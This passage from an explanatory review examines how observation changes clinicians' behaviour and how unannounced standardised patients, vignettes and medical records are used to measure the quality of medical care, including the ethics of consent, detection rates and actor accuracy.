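*Assessing the Quality of Sick Child Care Provided by Community Health Workers* (Miller, Amouzou and colleagues, 2015) compared register entries in Ethiopia for children whose consultations the researchers had watched with entries for children seen before they arrived. The differences were small, and the researchers concluded that observation had only a small positive effect. But a second clinician re-examined the observed children and found that about ten of the 37 with pneumonia had received the wrong treatment. The registers showed a mistake in only one of those cases. Records that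 miss most errors cannot show whether errors became less common, and the same doubt applies to the medical records in Ohio.

### What makes a large effect likely

The clearest pattern is that the effect depends on skill as well as effort. In Benin, about half the health workers had taken a course on the international guidelines for childhood illness. Open observation raised the median measure by 29.7 points among these trained workers, compared with 3.1 points among the untrained. That fits Leonard and Masatu's argument that observation can only lead clinicians to use what they already know. Trained workers consulted the guideline booklet in 92% of openly observed consultations and in 44% of the visits by the women with scripted stories. Every worker took the child's temperature under both conditions, so observation could not improve that measure.

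If trained staff react more to an observer than untrained staff do, open observation exaggerates the benefit of a training course. Rowe and colleagues raise this possibility for Benin but treat it cautiously, because the groups were small and some of the observers had taught the course. Staff may react more strongly to an observer who taught them.

A clinician also has to know, or guess, what will improve the score. Hand hygiene is the extreme case, since everyone on the ward knows what the observer is looking for and can do it in seconds. The German staff changed how often they used the dispenser but took about the same amount each time (2.9 ml with the student present, 2.8 ml without). Using a new tool is a similarly obvious target. In the Tanzanian trial *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm*, uptake of a digital decision aid was 95% with researchers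 in the room, compared with 76% in the larger trial it belonged to. The Ohio doctors had no comparably obvious way to improve their scores.

Hiding a study's purpose from doctors does not always help. The ten American paediatricians who prescribed fewer antibiotics while researchers audio-taped them thought the study was about communication. *An Observational Study of Antibiotic Prescribing Behavior and the Hawthorne Effect* (Mangione-Smith, Elliott and colleagues, 2002) reports that at one of their two practices, the doctors also diagnosed bacterial infections less often during the study, by 29 points. They may have guessed what a careful doctor should do without knowing what the researchers were counting. But the study data came from questionnaires that the doctors filled in after each visit, and the comparison data came from medical records, so some of the difference may come from how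 the visits were recorded.

Who is observing also seems to matter. In the German unit, the student recorded 70%, whereas a well-known hygiene specialist had recorded 80 to 85% over the years. This is suggestive at best, because the two did not watch at the same time, but it fits Leonard and Masatu's suspicion that their effect depended on the observer being a fellow doctor. A camera may be easier to ignore than a colleague. *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research* (Herath, Kulas and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies and found that 15% of participants said a camera had changed their behaviour (95% confidence interval 8 to 23%). However, the studies varied enormously, and the figure does not measure how much behaviour changed.

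It is harder to judge how much the effect depends on novelty. The effect faded within a morning in Arusha, and visits in Ohio were shorter on the second day. Participants in six of the camera studies said they grew more comfortable with time. But Leurent and colleagues saw no steady decline over a year of interviews. Test recording was higher on interview days in the first and last periods of the study and lower in the middle one, and they could not explain why. The German staff still reacted to hygiene audits after years of them, then went back to their usual habits as soon as the session ended.

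Feedback may explain the difference, since the German staff regularly heard the results of their audits and the Arusha doctors received no feedback. No study here tests that idea, so a long observation period is a reason to expect a smaller effect but doesn't guarantee one.

### Questions to ask of an observed study

- Did the researchers measure the same clinicians without an observer? A comparison between two observed days captures only what wore off, and a comparison with records captures only what people wrote down.
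- How much did the clinicians already know during the "unobserved" period? If they had agreed to take part or expected someone to read their notes, the baseline may be too high and the measured effect too small.
- Who was watching, and could that person's opinion or report affect the clinician? A senior colleague or a former trainer is likely to have more influence than a lay interviewer in the corridor.
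- How many consultations did each clinician complete under observation? Results for the first few and the last few, shown separately, are more useful than an assurance that everyone got used to the observer.
- Could the clinician work out what earned credit? "We did not reveal the hypothesis" is weak reassurance if good practice is obvious.
- Would trying harder have raised the score? For washing hands or asking routine questions it probably would. For recognising a rare disease it may not.
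- If the study compares two groups, did both have the same reason and the same ability to react? When they did not, observation can create a difference between them, hide one or, as with the nurses and physicians in Kaohsiung, reverse it.

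## Sending unannounced standardised patients

An actor posing as an ordinary patient can record what a doctor does when unaware of being assessed. This works only if the doctor believes the patient is real, the case has a known right answer and the actor remembers the consultation accurately. King, Das and colleagues (2019), in *How to do (or not to do)… using the standardized patient method*, warn that these studies raise practical and ethical problems beyond those of normal fieldwork.

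### A case that a healthy person can act

A healthy actor can describe a cough but can't show a doctor a broken arm. Researchers therefore choose conditions that a doctor should suspect from the history alone, and for which a normal examination doesn't change the right action. King, in a blog post about the method, gives tuberculosis as an example. A doctor should refer someone with a cough, night sweats and weight loss for testing, even if their chest sounds normal. For malaria, the actor reports a fever, and researchers check whether the clinic offers a test and gets the correct negative result. This measures how the clinic investigates suspected malaria, but not how it treats the disease.

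The case also has to be manageable in one consultation at every facility in the sample. Using this and other rules, a Tanzanian team chose four conditions: respiratory infection, suspected malaria, tuberculosis and asthma.

Luck and Peabody (2002), in *Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice*, were able to run a more ambitious study in four Californian clinics. They wrote two cases each for chronic lung disease, diabetes, vascular disease and depression. For each case, an expert panel drew up a checklist of 35 to 45 items from national guidelines. The list for one lung case included taking a smoking history, listening to the lungs and checking that the patient used an inhaler properly. It also included an item for whether the doctor wanted to admit the patient to hospital, as admission was unnecessary in this case.

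The script sets what the actor volunteers and what the doctor has to ask for. An actor who volunteers everything leaves the doctor nothing to find out, while one who volunteers very little may be harder to diagnose than a real patient, as with the diarrhoea in the Benin study.

Before the visits begin, researchers also have to decide what counts as good care. Kwan and colleagues point out that doctors' rankings can depend on whether the score rewards questions asked or correct management, and whether it penalises unnecessary drugs. They recommend reporting each component separately, because no weighting is obviously correct.

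### Training the actors

Fitzpatrick and Tumlinson (2017), in *Strategies for Optimal Implementation of Simulated Clients for Measuring Quality of Care*, describe studies of family planning clinics in Kenya and drug sellers in Uganda. They suggest giving applicants for the acting roles a memory test. They advise against the lead researcher playing the patient, because someone with a hypothesis may unconsciously steer the conversation towards it. The Ugandan actors had to read and write English to work with the lead researcher, so they were better educated than the shops' usual customers, and sellers may treat educated customers differently.

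Training in these two studies took 24 to 40 hours, but Fitzpatrick and Tumlinson cite another study that used 250. Actors rehearse the story, practise completing the checklist and learn not to give hints to a struggling clinician. In Uganda, the actors had trouble understanding the checklist during a pilot, so the team cut it from 46 items to 18. A shorter list is easier to complete accurately but covers less of the visit.

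Actors also need a way to refuse treatment. Clinicians sometimes recommend unnecessary injections, and even an unsterilised thermometer can be a risk. The Kenyan actors could say that they had to ask their husbands or find the money first. For *Irrational Use of Medicine in the Treatment of Presumptive Asthma*, researchers in China physically examined five young women to make sure they had no symptoms of their own, then trained them for about two weeks and taught them standard phrases for refusing invasive procedures. Fitzpatrick and Tumlinson recommend changing the design or using another method if clinicians are unlikely to accept a refusal.

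### Whether to ask the doctors first

The doctors are research subjects, so research ethics normally requires their consent. Researchers usually compromise by asking for it months ahead without saying when the visits will happen. In California, 144 of 163 eligible doctors agreed to see standardised patients at some point over two academic years.

These doctors know that some visit will be a test. A doctor who sees 80 patients a week and expects one actor in six months has roughly a one in 2,000 chance of meeting the actor in each consultation, which gives little reason to work harder all day. But an actor usually presents as a new patient with a tidy history, so a doctor may take special care with such patients. Doctors might also take a little more care with everyone, and asking them later which patients seemed suspicious would not reveal this.

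Refusals can also distort the results. The 19 Californian doctors who declined were 12% of those eligible. If they had taken part and scored 20 points lower on average than the others, the overall average would have been about two points lower.

The alternative is to ask an ethics committee to waive consent. *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* lists the five conditions in US regulations:

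- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- Researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
- They use identifiable information only if the study needs it.
- The waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare.
- Subjects receive further information afterwards where appropriate.

Supporters of waivers argue that asking for consent can spoil the measurement and that the risk to doctors is small. Two ethics committees accepted both points for *Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India*. Doctors in the two cities met at association meetings and through tuberculosis programmes, so asking for consent would have made them more likely to detect the standardised patients. For a study of drug sellers in Uganda, the ethics committee waived both consent and any later explanation. Many of the sellers were informal traders who might have been breaking the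 law, and a signed consent form could have identified them. Fitzpatrick and Tumlinson also thought the sellers would not believe that the data were only for research, so explaining the study afterwards might cause more fear than saying nothing.

The main objection to waiving consent is that it allows researchers to deceive people at work without their permission, even if no harm follows. The deception also happens in a consulting room, which doctors expect to be private. *Simulation-based education* notes that clinicians may feel betrayed by an unannounced visit even if they consented months earlier. They may feel this more strongly if they never consented. South Africa's constitution protects informed consent, so foreign researchers working there cannot simply rely on a waiver that would satisfy an ethics committee at home.

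Doctors who consent can still be deceived. *Incognito standardized patients for studying healthcare stigma* (Meng, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which doctors agreed to a study of communication with "marginalized patients". The researchers did not tell them that it measured whether they gave worse care to patients with HIV or to gay men, because knowing this would have put the doctors on their guard. They report results only for groups, but acknowledge that a data breach could damage a doctor's reputation or job, and recommend disclosing that risk when asking for consent.

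The argument for waiving consent is weaker on practicability than on risk. Since 88% of the Californian doctors agreed to take part, researchers can't assume that asking for consent makes a study impossible. They need a specific reason to think that asking would change the result, as the Indian team had. The claim of minimal risk depends on nobody using the results against individual doctors. The Kenyan researchers gave managers and officials only combined results from all 19 facilities.

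That protection is harder to provide when a health service wants to give doctors individual feedback. In a post published by Oxford University Press (2016), researchers who use the method propose treating it like peer review, so that employers could not use the results to discipline doctors or cut their pay, and courts could not demand the results. They also report that the American Medical Association had shelved its ethics committee's recommendation to endorse "secret shopper" patients.

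There are also intermediate options. For *The Quality of Counseling for Headache OTC Medications in German Community Pharmacies*, researchers wrote to tell every selected pharmacy that visits would take place in 2020, but did not ask for consent. In the Kenyan study, researchers asked for consent from facility managers rather than the staff the actors would meet. In *Exploring the usability of simulated patient methodology in dental clinics*, a survey in Western Australia, a dentist thought covert calls would be ethical if staff knew to expect them but not who would be calling, and a dental assistant suggested telling only the owner or manager.

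Telling doctors about the study afterwards respects them more, but it can affect the data. Ethics committees may require researchers to let doctors withdraw their results once they know about the deception. If the worst performers are the most likely to withdraw, the average of the remaining results will be too high.

Real patients are also affected, and nobody asks for their consent. The *CMC letter to Clancy re Patient Experience Study (2015)* complained that actors in a US veterans' study had taken real appointments and tied up laboratory tests. Researchers can limit the disruption by making fewer visits or choosing quiet times, but doctors may work differently at those times.

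### Name, appointment and visit

In a walk-in clinic, an actor may need little more than suitable clothes and money. Fitzpatrick and Tumlinson recommend that actors match the dress and hairstyle of ordinary patients and remove watches, wedding rings and phones that suggest wealth. The Ugandan actors carried used banknotes in small denominations so that shops could give change and the purchase would look normal.

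Where patients must register, the actor also needs an identity that the practice will accept. Actors in a South African tuberculosis study used their own names to reduce the risk of detection. But a visit under a real name could end up in the actor's own medical record, a risk the stigma researchers also raise. An invented name avoids this, although someone at the practice may have to help create the record.

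The timing of visits also matters. Kwan and colleagues describe a study in Mumbai that randomly assigned actors to morning or evening sessions and found that doctors managed the same cases worse in the evening. If one actor had made most of the evening visits, the researchers could have attributed the worse care to that actor instead of the time of day. However, random scheduling is expensive because actors can no longer visit several neighbouring clinics on the same day.

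A doctor who meets the same actor with two different stories is likely to notice. *Tuberculosis care quality in urban Nigeria* used different actors for different cases, and supervisors questioned each actor right after the visit.

### What the actor remembers

Luck and Peabody checked the actors' memories against hidden recordings. They trained 45 professional actors and obtained one usable recording each from 40 of them. Immediately after the visit, the actors marked every checklist item as done or not done. A trained records abstractor then scored a transcript of the recording using the same criteria.

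The actors' reports and the recordings agreed on 91% of 1,258 items. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81. The actors reported 95% of the items that the recordings showed a doctor had done (the sensitivity) and correctly marked 85% of the remaining items as not done (the specificity).

The actors were therefore more likely to give credit wrongly than to withhold it, and about two thirds of the disagreements favoured the doctor. Luck and Peabody had told them to give the doctor the benefit of any doubt. The published rates imply that doctors did about 60% of the items and that the actors reported about 63%:

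0.95 × 60% + 0.15 × 40% = 63%

A three-point difference matters little in most studies. But if doctors did only 30% of the items and the error rates were the same, the actors would report 39%, because there would be more omitted items to credit by mistake. The Californian data suggest that this estimate is too pessimistic, since the actors' scores stayed close to the recorded ones across visits. Still, researchers working where care is much poorer would be wise to make their own recordings.

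Luck and Peabody also could not use the recordings to check the physical examination, so they left out 287 items that an actor could see or feel but a recorder could not hear. For instance, only the actor could report whether the doctor checked the patient's legs for swelling.

### Finding out who noticed

After the visits, researchers ask the doctors whether they suspected any patient of being an actor. King recommends also asking for details, so that the team can check whether each suspicion was correct. Doctors who know about the study may well suspect a few real patients.

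The most informative evidence comes from a US trial of how drug advertising affects the treatment of depression. Between May 2003 and May 2004, 18 actors made 298 visits to 152 primary care doctors in three cities. Within two weeks of each visit, the doctor received a form asking whether they had suspected an actor, and doctors returned 296 forms. They clearly identified the actor in 5% of visits and had at least some suspicion in 23.6%. In 12.8%, they correctly detected the actor before or during the visit, when detection could still affect what they did.

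*Recognizing and Managing Depression in Primary Care* (1999) reports a detection rate of 22.8%. Three weeks after the final visit, researchers told doctors that actors had visited them posing as patients, and asked the doctors to name or describe the patient. Most detections came at the end of a second visit or later, so they probably had little effect on care. Brown, Abelson and colleagues also counted detection and suspicion separately in *Fielding standardized patients in primary care settings* (1998), a study of Canadian community practices.

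| Setting | How the researchers checked | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| US depression trial | Form within two weeks, clear detection | 5% |
| US depression trial | Same form, correct detection before or during the visit | 12.8% |
| US depression trial | Same form, any suspicion | 23.6% |
| Tanzanian health facilities | Survey after all visits, with details checked | 5% |
| Ugandan drug shops | Separate survey of the same shops | 3% |
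| Chinese telemedicine | No doctor voiced suspicion | 0% |

The zero comes from *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine* and is the least reliable figure in the table, because a doctor who suspects a patient has little reason to say so during the consultation. The Kenyan figure has the same weakness. It is based on one actor's report, across 134 visits, that a provider had questioned whether she was genuine.

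In Luck and Peabody's study, doctors reported detecting the actor in 27 of the 40 recorded visits, a far higher rate than any of these. The number may be a misprint, because in their discussion they write only that "some" actors were detected, an unlikely description of two thirds. The actors' accuracy does not depend on the detection rate, because each actor was checked against a recording of the same consultation, whether or not the doctor was suspicious.

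The setting also affects detection. The American doctors were less often suspicious in health maintenance organisations, which provide care to enrolled members, than in solo practices. In Tanzania, King found more detection in rural facilities, where a stranger stands out, than in busy urban ones. In Uganda, however, the detection rate was no higher in rural areas.

Many studies report no detection figures. A review published in 2007 found 40 papers from 21 projects that had sent incognito patients to doctors, and called for agreement on how to report the actors' accuracy and consistency. *A systematic review of the use of unannounced standardized patients (2025)* included 128 articles, of which 48 gave no information on detection. Only 62% reported any measure of reliability or of how faithfully actors played their parts.

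### How much detection changes the score

In the US depression trial, doctors who strongly suspected that the patient was an actor made more referrals to mental health professionals, but did not differ in prescribing antidepressants or recommending follow-up. The doctors rarely thought that suspicion had changed their behaviour, but people are poor judges of that. The referrals don't prove that it did, because a doctor who finds a patient's story strange might both suspect an actor and want a specialist's opinion.

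The effect on an average score is easy to calculate. Suppose doctors score U when they suspect nothing and h points more when they detect the actor. If they detect a share d of the visits, the average is:

(1 − d) × U + d × (U + h) = U + d × h

Detection therefore inflates the average by d times h. Leonard and Masatu found a rise of 13 points when an observer entered the room in Arusha. If h is also 13 points, a detection rate of 5% adds 0.65 points, a rate of 12.8% adds 1.7, and a rate of 23.6% adds 3.1. If the Californian figure of 27 in 40 is correct, detection would add 8.8 points.

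The value of h is much less certain than that of d. Schwartz, Weiner and Binns-Calvey (2011), in *Comparing Announced with Unannounced Standardized Patients for Assessing Diagnostic Error*, used the same actors and cases to compare 59 final-year medical students who knew they were seeing actors with 111 qualified internists who did not. The internists had 0.43 times the students' odds of planning appropriate care (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.67). For example, if 70% of the students planned appropriate care, that ratio would mean about 50% of the internists did.

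Schwartz and colleagues call their result a lower bound because they assume that internists are at least as competent and motivated as students. But the students worked in a test centre without a waiting room full of patients, and they may have practised asking every expected question more recently. The gap therefore includes more than the effect of knowing about the test. *Directly Observed Care* takes the opposite view of the Hawthorne effect, citing similar patterns of care in studies where clinicians knew they were being observed and studies where they did not. That comparison also involves different studies, so neither source settles how large h is.

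Discarding the detected visits can introduce a new error. A doctor who asks more questions has more chances to notice a gap in the story, so the discarded visits may include some of the best doctors' ordinary work. For the same reason, the difference between detected and undetected visits does not isolate h. Reporting the average with and without the detected visits shows whether excluding them changes the result.

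Detection matters more when its rate differs between the groups being compared. If doctors detect 10% of actors in rural clinics and 2% in cities, an h of 13 points makes rural care look about one point better, relative to city care, than it is. A separate problem is that consenting to the study can make doctors more careful with every patient. If knowing about the study raises every score by two points, the average is two points too high even if no doctor detects an actor.

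### What an actor cannot bring

Actors only pretend to need care, so studies can't use them to assess some procedures, such as delivering a baby or fitting an intrauterine device. They also tend to describe their symptoms more clearly than real patients, who may be confused or leave out something important. A doctor who manages the scripted case well may therefore do worse with a real patient who has the same condition.

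*Simulated patients and their reality* rejects the idea that the method is valid only if actors can substitute for real patients. That is a reasonable defence when the aim is to compare doctors, because they all face the same case. It is less helpful for estimating what share of real patients receive correct treatment, since that also depends on how patients describe their symptoms and which doctors they choose. Kwan and colleagues illustrate the effect of patients' choice of doctor with a village where one doctor scores 0 and the other 100. The average doctor scores 50, but if 80% of patients go to the better one, the average patient receives care that scores 80.

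Most actors also appear as new patients, although much of medicine is follow-up. Doctors may leave some advice or screening for a later appointment that never happens, and the checklist then counts it as an omission. Luck and Peabody tried to limit this by choosing cases that needed immediate action and separately analysing the items that could wait. *Fielding incognito standardised patients as 'known' patients in a controlled trial* (Maiburg, Rethans and colleagues, 2004) tested whether actors could pose as patients already known to a general practice.

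Researchers can also train real patients. For *Comparison of patient exit interviews with unannounced standardised patients*, researchers in Zambia explained a survey about the experience of care to 1,111 people with HIV before their appointments, without telling the clinic staff. These patients reported more negative experiences than 2,415 untrained patients. The trained patients had a real disease and history at the clinic, but their cases differed, so the researchers lost the control that a script provides.

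### How many visits one doctor needs

One visit to each of 100 doctors can give a useful average for the group. If their scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval extends about four points either side of the average. A single visit is a much less reliable measure of any one doctor, because the score also depends on the actor, the case and the kind of day the doctor was having.

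Researchers can estimate how much of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between doctors. If that share is ρ, the reliability of the average of k visits is:

k × ρ / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Two US studies, one of them apparently the depression trial, had actors rate primary care doctors, most of whom received two visits. The share was 0.46 for gathering information. It was 0.40 in one study and 0.30 in the other for supporting the patient's autonomy. The table shows how many visits would be needed, given these values, to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common threshold for judging individuals.

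| Skill | One visit | Two visits | Visits needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 0.46 | 0.63 | 5 |
| Supporting autonomy, first study | 0.40 | 0.57 | 6 |
| Supporting autonomy, second study | 0.30 | 0.46 | 10 |

*Directly Observed Care* argues that very few encounters are enough to assess the quality of care. That is plausible for a clinic or a large group of doctors, but these figures do not support it for an individual doctor. The figures may also be optimistic, because a doctor who is good with depressed patients may be poor with chest pain, and a fair score would have to cover both.

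The cost depends mostly on how often a team uses the actors it has trained. Kwan and colleagues found that recruitment, training and preparation were the largest expense, and say that in large samples the method's cost is similar to or lower than other methods'. US programmes have paid actors $15 to $25 an hour for visits lasting two to four hours, or $30 to $100 a visit. Five visits to each of 100 doctors would cost $15,000 to $50,000 in actors' pay alone, and would take up 500 appointments.

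## Comparing unannounced visits with tests and records

An unannounced visit shows what a doctor did, but a poor result doesn't show that the doctor would have done better if watched. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education* (Hashimoto, Hasdianda and colleagues, 2026) offers such results as an example of the Hawthorne effect. Incognito actors found that health care teams screened only 15% of patients for depression, and that 5% of clinicians cleaned their hands before an examination. The paper gives no score for the same teams under open observation, so the example can't show what an observer would have changed. Showing that requires a second measurement of the same doctors, or at least similar ones, when they know they are being watched.

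### The same four cases in the clinic and in a test

*Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?* (Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues, 1991) came close to a direct comparison. The researchers invited all 442 general practitioners in the Dutch province of Limburg to accept standardised patients, and 137 agreed. They chose 39 who worked within 30 km of the university and used three for a pilot. Of the other 36, 34 completed both halves of the study.

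The actors presented four cases: a tension headache, acute diarrhoea, shoulder pain and a check-up for type 2 diabetes. For each case, Dutch national standards listed obligatory actions and some intermediate ones, which were harmless but not essential. The researchers counted anything else as superfluous. For the headache, asking where it hurt was obligatory, measuring blood pressure was intermediate and ordering laboratory tests was superfluous.

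The incognito visits began at least a year after the doctors had consented, and no doctor detected an actor in any of the 156 visits. Five months after the visits, the doctors came to the medical school and saw the same four cases in rooms set up like their own, each played by an actor they had not met. This time they knew that the team was testing and filming them. The team told them to do their best and ignore the clock, and said that the quality of their consultations would count rather than the quantity.

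| Total for the four cases | Incognito visits | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory actions (out of 68) | 37.1 (55%) | 49.1 (72%) |
| Intermediate actions (out of 29) | 8.5 (29%) | 12.4 (43%) |
| Superfluous actions | 9.1 | 20.3 |
| All actions | 54.7 | 81.8 |
| Minutes | 38.7 | 55.6 |

The rise of 17 percentage points in obligatory actions is good evidence of a know-do gap, because the same doctors could do more on the same cases than they had done in their own practices. But superfluous actions more than doubled and made up about two fifths of the added actions. A study that counted every action would find a 50% increase in the test, whereas obligatory actions rose by 32%.

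The doctors also took 44% longer in the test. They worked at nearly the same pace (1.5 actions a minute, against 1.4 in the clinic) and carried out slightly fewer obligatory actions per minute (0.88 against 0.96), so they did more mainly by spending longer with each patient. They may have done so because of the cameras or because nobody was waiting outside, and the study can't separate the two. Rethans and colleagues wrote that it would be interesting to repeat the test under time pressure, which would help separate them.

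The gap varied by case. Doctors completed 65% of the obligatory actions for shoulder pain in the clinic and 75% in the test, but for diabetes the figures were 34% and 58%. When asked about the diabetes case, the doctors said they would normally spread the work over several consultations, so they had probably postponed some of the missing care.

Even with unlimited time, the doctors left out 28% of the obligatory actions. They may not have known about these or thought them necessary. The actors were highly satisfied with nearly all the consultations, and Rethans and colleagues questioned whether the standards required too much.

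### Good in the test, good in the clinic?

A doctor's rank in the test did not predict his or her rank in the clinic. The correlation between total scores was −0.04, and for obligatory actions it was 0.00. Comparing the average scores would not have shown this, because if every doctor had carried out exactly 27 more actions in the test, the averages would have differed but the scores would have been perfectly correlated.

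Correcting test scores by subtracting 17 points would give this group's average for obligatory actions in the clinic, but it would give the wrong score for most of the individual doctors.

With only 34 doctors, though, the estimate of −0.04 is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the sample size, runs from about −0.37 to 0.30. Four cases are also too few to score a doctor reliably, and unreliable scores make correlations look weaker than they are. If each four-case total had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3, which is at the upper end of that interval. The study rules out a close link between doctors' scores in the two settings, but a moderate link between their underlying abilities remains possible.

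Rethans and colleagues found a stronger link once they took time into account. They divided a doctor's obligatory actions by all the doctor's actions to get an efficiency score, and then divided again by the length of the consultations:

efficiency-time score = (obligatory actions ÷ all actions) ÷ minutes

On this score, the correlation between performance in the test and in the clinic was 0.45, or 0.77 without the diabetes case. The researchers concluded that an examination can predict performance if it considers efficiency and time as well as the number of actions.

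The simpler explanation is that slow doctors were slow in both the test and the clinic. Consultation time alone had a correlation of 0.49 between the two settings, slightly higher than the combined score, while efficiency alone had almost none. In the test, efficiency varied little between doctors (mean 0.60, standard deviation 0.04), but total time varied much more (mean 56 minutes, standard deviation 16). The combined score divides efficiency by time, so it mainly measures speed. The test can apparently predict which doctors will take longest in the clinic, but that does not identify the ones who give the best care.

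### Tests that scored below the clinic

The Dutch result does not hold for every kind of test. In an earlier study, *Simulated patients in general practice*, Rethans and van Boven (1987) sent actors with symptoms of a urinary infection to 48 general practitioners and gave the same doctors a written simulation two months later. The overall scores did not differ substantially, but in a more detailed analysis the doctors did significantly better with the actors. On paper, where they knew they were being tested, they again proposed more unnecessary actions, but this time they did not perform better.

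John Peabody, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, and his colleagues wanted a cheaper way to assess doctors than sending them actors posing as patients. In *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000), 20 doctors at two US Department of Veterans Affairs medical centres each saw eight incognito actors and answered vignettes describing the same cases. The team scored the visits, the vignettes and the doctors' notes against the same criteria. The average score was 76.2% for the visits, 71.0% for the vignettes and 65.6% for the notes.

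Peabody, Luck and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes* (2004), using computerised vignettes and 116 doctors at four sites, two of them private medical centres. Some doctors saw actors, some completed vignettes and some did both. Doctors scored 73% when measured by visits, 68% by vignettes and 63% by records, according to UCSF's press release, *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004).

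In both studies, doctors scored about five points lower on a test they knew about than with patients they took to be real. If knowing about a test generally raised scores more than the test format lowered them, doctors would have scored higher on the vignettes. These results are evidence against a general rule that doctors do better in tests than in practice.

They do not show that the doctors were working at their best in the clinic. In Leonard and Masatu's model, the score in ordinary work is λ × θ, the share delivered times the doctor's best. A vignette also captures only a share of θ, which can be called m. The 2004 scores then give:

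λ × θ = 73 and m × θ = 68, so m = 0.93 × λ

Since λ cannot exceed 1, the vignettes captured at most 93% of what these doctors could do. If the vignettes captured 93%, the doctors had no know-do gap. If they captured 80%, the doctors' best score would be 85%, which is 12 percentage points above their score in ordinary work. The averages are equally consistent with both figures.

A vignette could plausibly miss some of a doctor's ability for several reasons. A doctor at a keyboard doesn't hear the patient wheeze, and may not bother to type a routine step they would do without thinking. The doctor may also try less hard on a form than with a patient, especially when the form has no consequences.

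The visit scores may also have been slightly too high, partly because the doctors knew that actors might come during the year. Luck and Peabody's hidden recordings, from the same Californian project, suggest that actors also added about three points by giving doctors the benefit of the doubt. Subtracting those points would leave the visits at 70%, still no lower than the vignettes.

Peabody went further and described the vignettes as a very precise measure of an individual doctor's strengths and weaknesses. Similar averages can't establish that, because two instruments can both average 70% while ranking the doctors in opposite orders. The Dutch correlations are also a reason for caution. The 2000 paper made a more modest claim, recommending vignettes for measuring the care provided by a group of physicians.

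### Patients whose circumstances matter

Vignettes are particularly ill-suited to testing whether a doctor notices something that doesn't look medical. Saul Weiner, a physician at the University of Illinois Chicago (UIC), and his colleagues study "contextual errors", which are treatment plans that suit the disease but not the patient's life. In UIC's *Physicians Perform Poorly When Patients Need Special Care*, Weiner gives the example of a patient whose diabetes is out of control because he has lost his health insurance and can't afford his medicine. Increasing the dose follows the protocol but won't help him. If a written case mentioned the lost insurance, most readers would guess that it mattered.

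Weiner's team therefore hid such hints in the conversation of incognito actors. According to American Medical News (2010), the actors made 399 visits to 111 internists in Chicago and Milwaukee between 2007 and 2009. Each script contained a biomedical hint, such as wheezing at night in a patient with asthma, and a contextual one, such as unemployment. The internists followed up 63% of the biomedical hints and 51% of the contextual ones. When neither hint led to a complication, 73% of their plans were free of error. When both did, only 9% were. (These are not error rates for ordinary practice, where far fewer patients bring two hidden complications.)

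Because the study had no announced visits, Schwartz and colleagues compared the internists' visits with the 59 students' announced ones. The internists had lower odds of planning appropriate care. They also had 0.45 times the students' odds of following up a biomedical hint and 0.66 times the odds of following up a contextual one. Schwartz and colleagues concluded that unannounced patients are "at least 1.5 to 2.3 times more difficult" than announced ones.

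Those multiples refer to odds, and the differences in percentage points are smaller. If 63% of internists' responses to biomedical hints were adequate, an odds ratio of 0.45 implies about 79% for the students. For contextual hints, the figures are 51% for internists and about 61% for students. The conversion is rough because the published ratios adjust for other factors.

To isolate the effect of awareness, a study would need to assess both students and internists in both announced and unannounced conditions. The reanalysis only compares students in an announced test with internists in unannounced visits, so awareness changes together with training and setting. Suppose 70% of the students and 50% of the internists planned appropriate care. If 80% of the internists would have done so in the students' test, the drop from test centre to clinic would be 30 points. If only 60% would have, because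 they were out of practice at tests, the drop would be 10 points.

Even if the internists were as able and motivated as Schwartz and colleagues assume, the result would be a lower bound on the total difference in performance between a test centre and a working clinic. The effect of knowing they are being assessed could be a small part of that difference.

### Telling doctors how they did

If doctors know more than they use, telling them what they missed might be enough to change their work. Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care* with 59 doctors and nurse practitioners in New Jersey. All of them knew that four actors would visit over 18 months. After the first two visits, each clinician received a report and a coaching call about the results, and then two more actors came. The clinicians carried out 46%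 of the expected actions before the feedback and 56% afterwards.

Most of the improvement came from three measures. Proper advice on quitting smoking rose from 24% to 58%, identification of depression from 52% to 70%, and management of back pain without opioids from 74% to 84%. The other five measures, which included finding out why a patient was not taking diabetes medicine, showed no significant change. General extra effort would probably have raised more of them, so the pattern fits better with clinicians learning, or remembering, what good care for a smoker involves.

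Knowing the criteria does not always change how doctors perform. In *Measuring physicians' performances by using simulated patients*, Norman, Neufeld and colleagues (1985) asked eight family doctors to help write the scoring criteria for seven cases. Actors presenting those cases then visited the same doctors and seven others undetected. The doctors who had helped write the criteria did no better than the others. This may be a know-do gap, although a comparison of eight doctors with seven could easily miss a moderate difference. The New Jersey clinicians may have changed because they received their own scores as well as the criteria.

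The New Jersey care scores had no comparison group, so some of the ten points may have another cause. The team also emailed clinicians after each visit to identify the actor, so by the third visit the clinicians had experience of the actors. Clinicians reported that they had suspected an actor in 19 visits and believed the patient was real in 73, and they did not reply about the other 125. Suspicion was not associated with better scores. This is mild evidence against a large effect of awareness, because 19 visits are few and so many replies are missing.

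Schwartz and colleagues also looked for changes in the care of real patients by comparing the practices' insurance claims with those of similar practices. Diabetes costs rose less in the practices that had received feedback, as the team had predicted. But the clinicians had not improved on either diabetes measure with the actors, so it is hard to credit the savings to better diabetes care.

### Care that was never written down, and care that never happened

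The notes scored lowest in both of Peabody's comparisons. *Measuring compliance with preventive care guidelines* (Dresselhaus and colleagues, 2000) covered seven items of preventive care in 160 incognito visits to 20 doctors, apparently the same visits as in Peabody's first study. The notes underestimated preventive care by 16% compared with the actors' checklists. They scored lower than the checklists on all seven items, but lower than the vignettes on only four. Adding what the actors and vignettes showed to what the notes contained raised the overall score from 46% to 72%. The higher figure does not measure care given, because a vignette records what a doctor would do.

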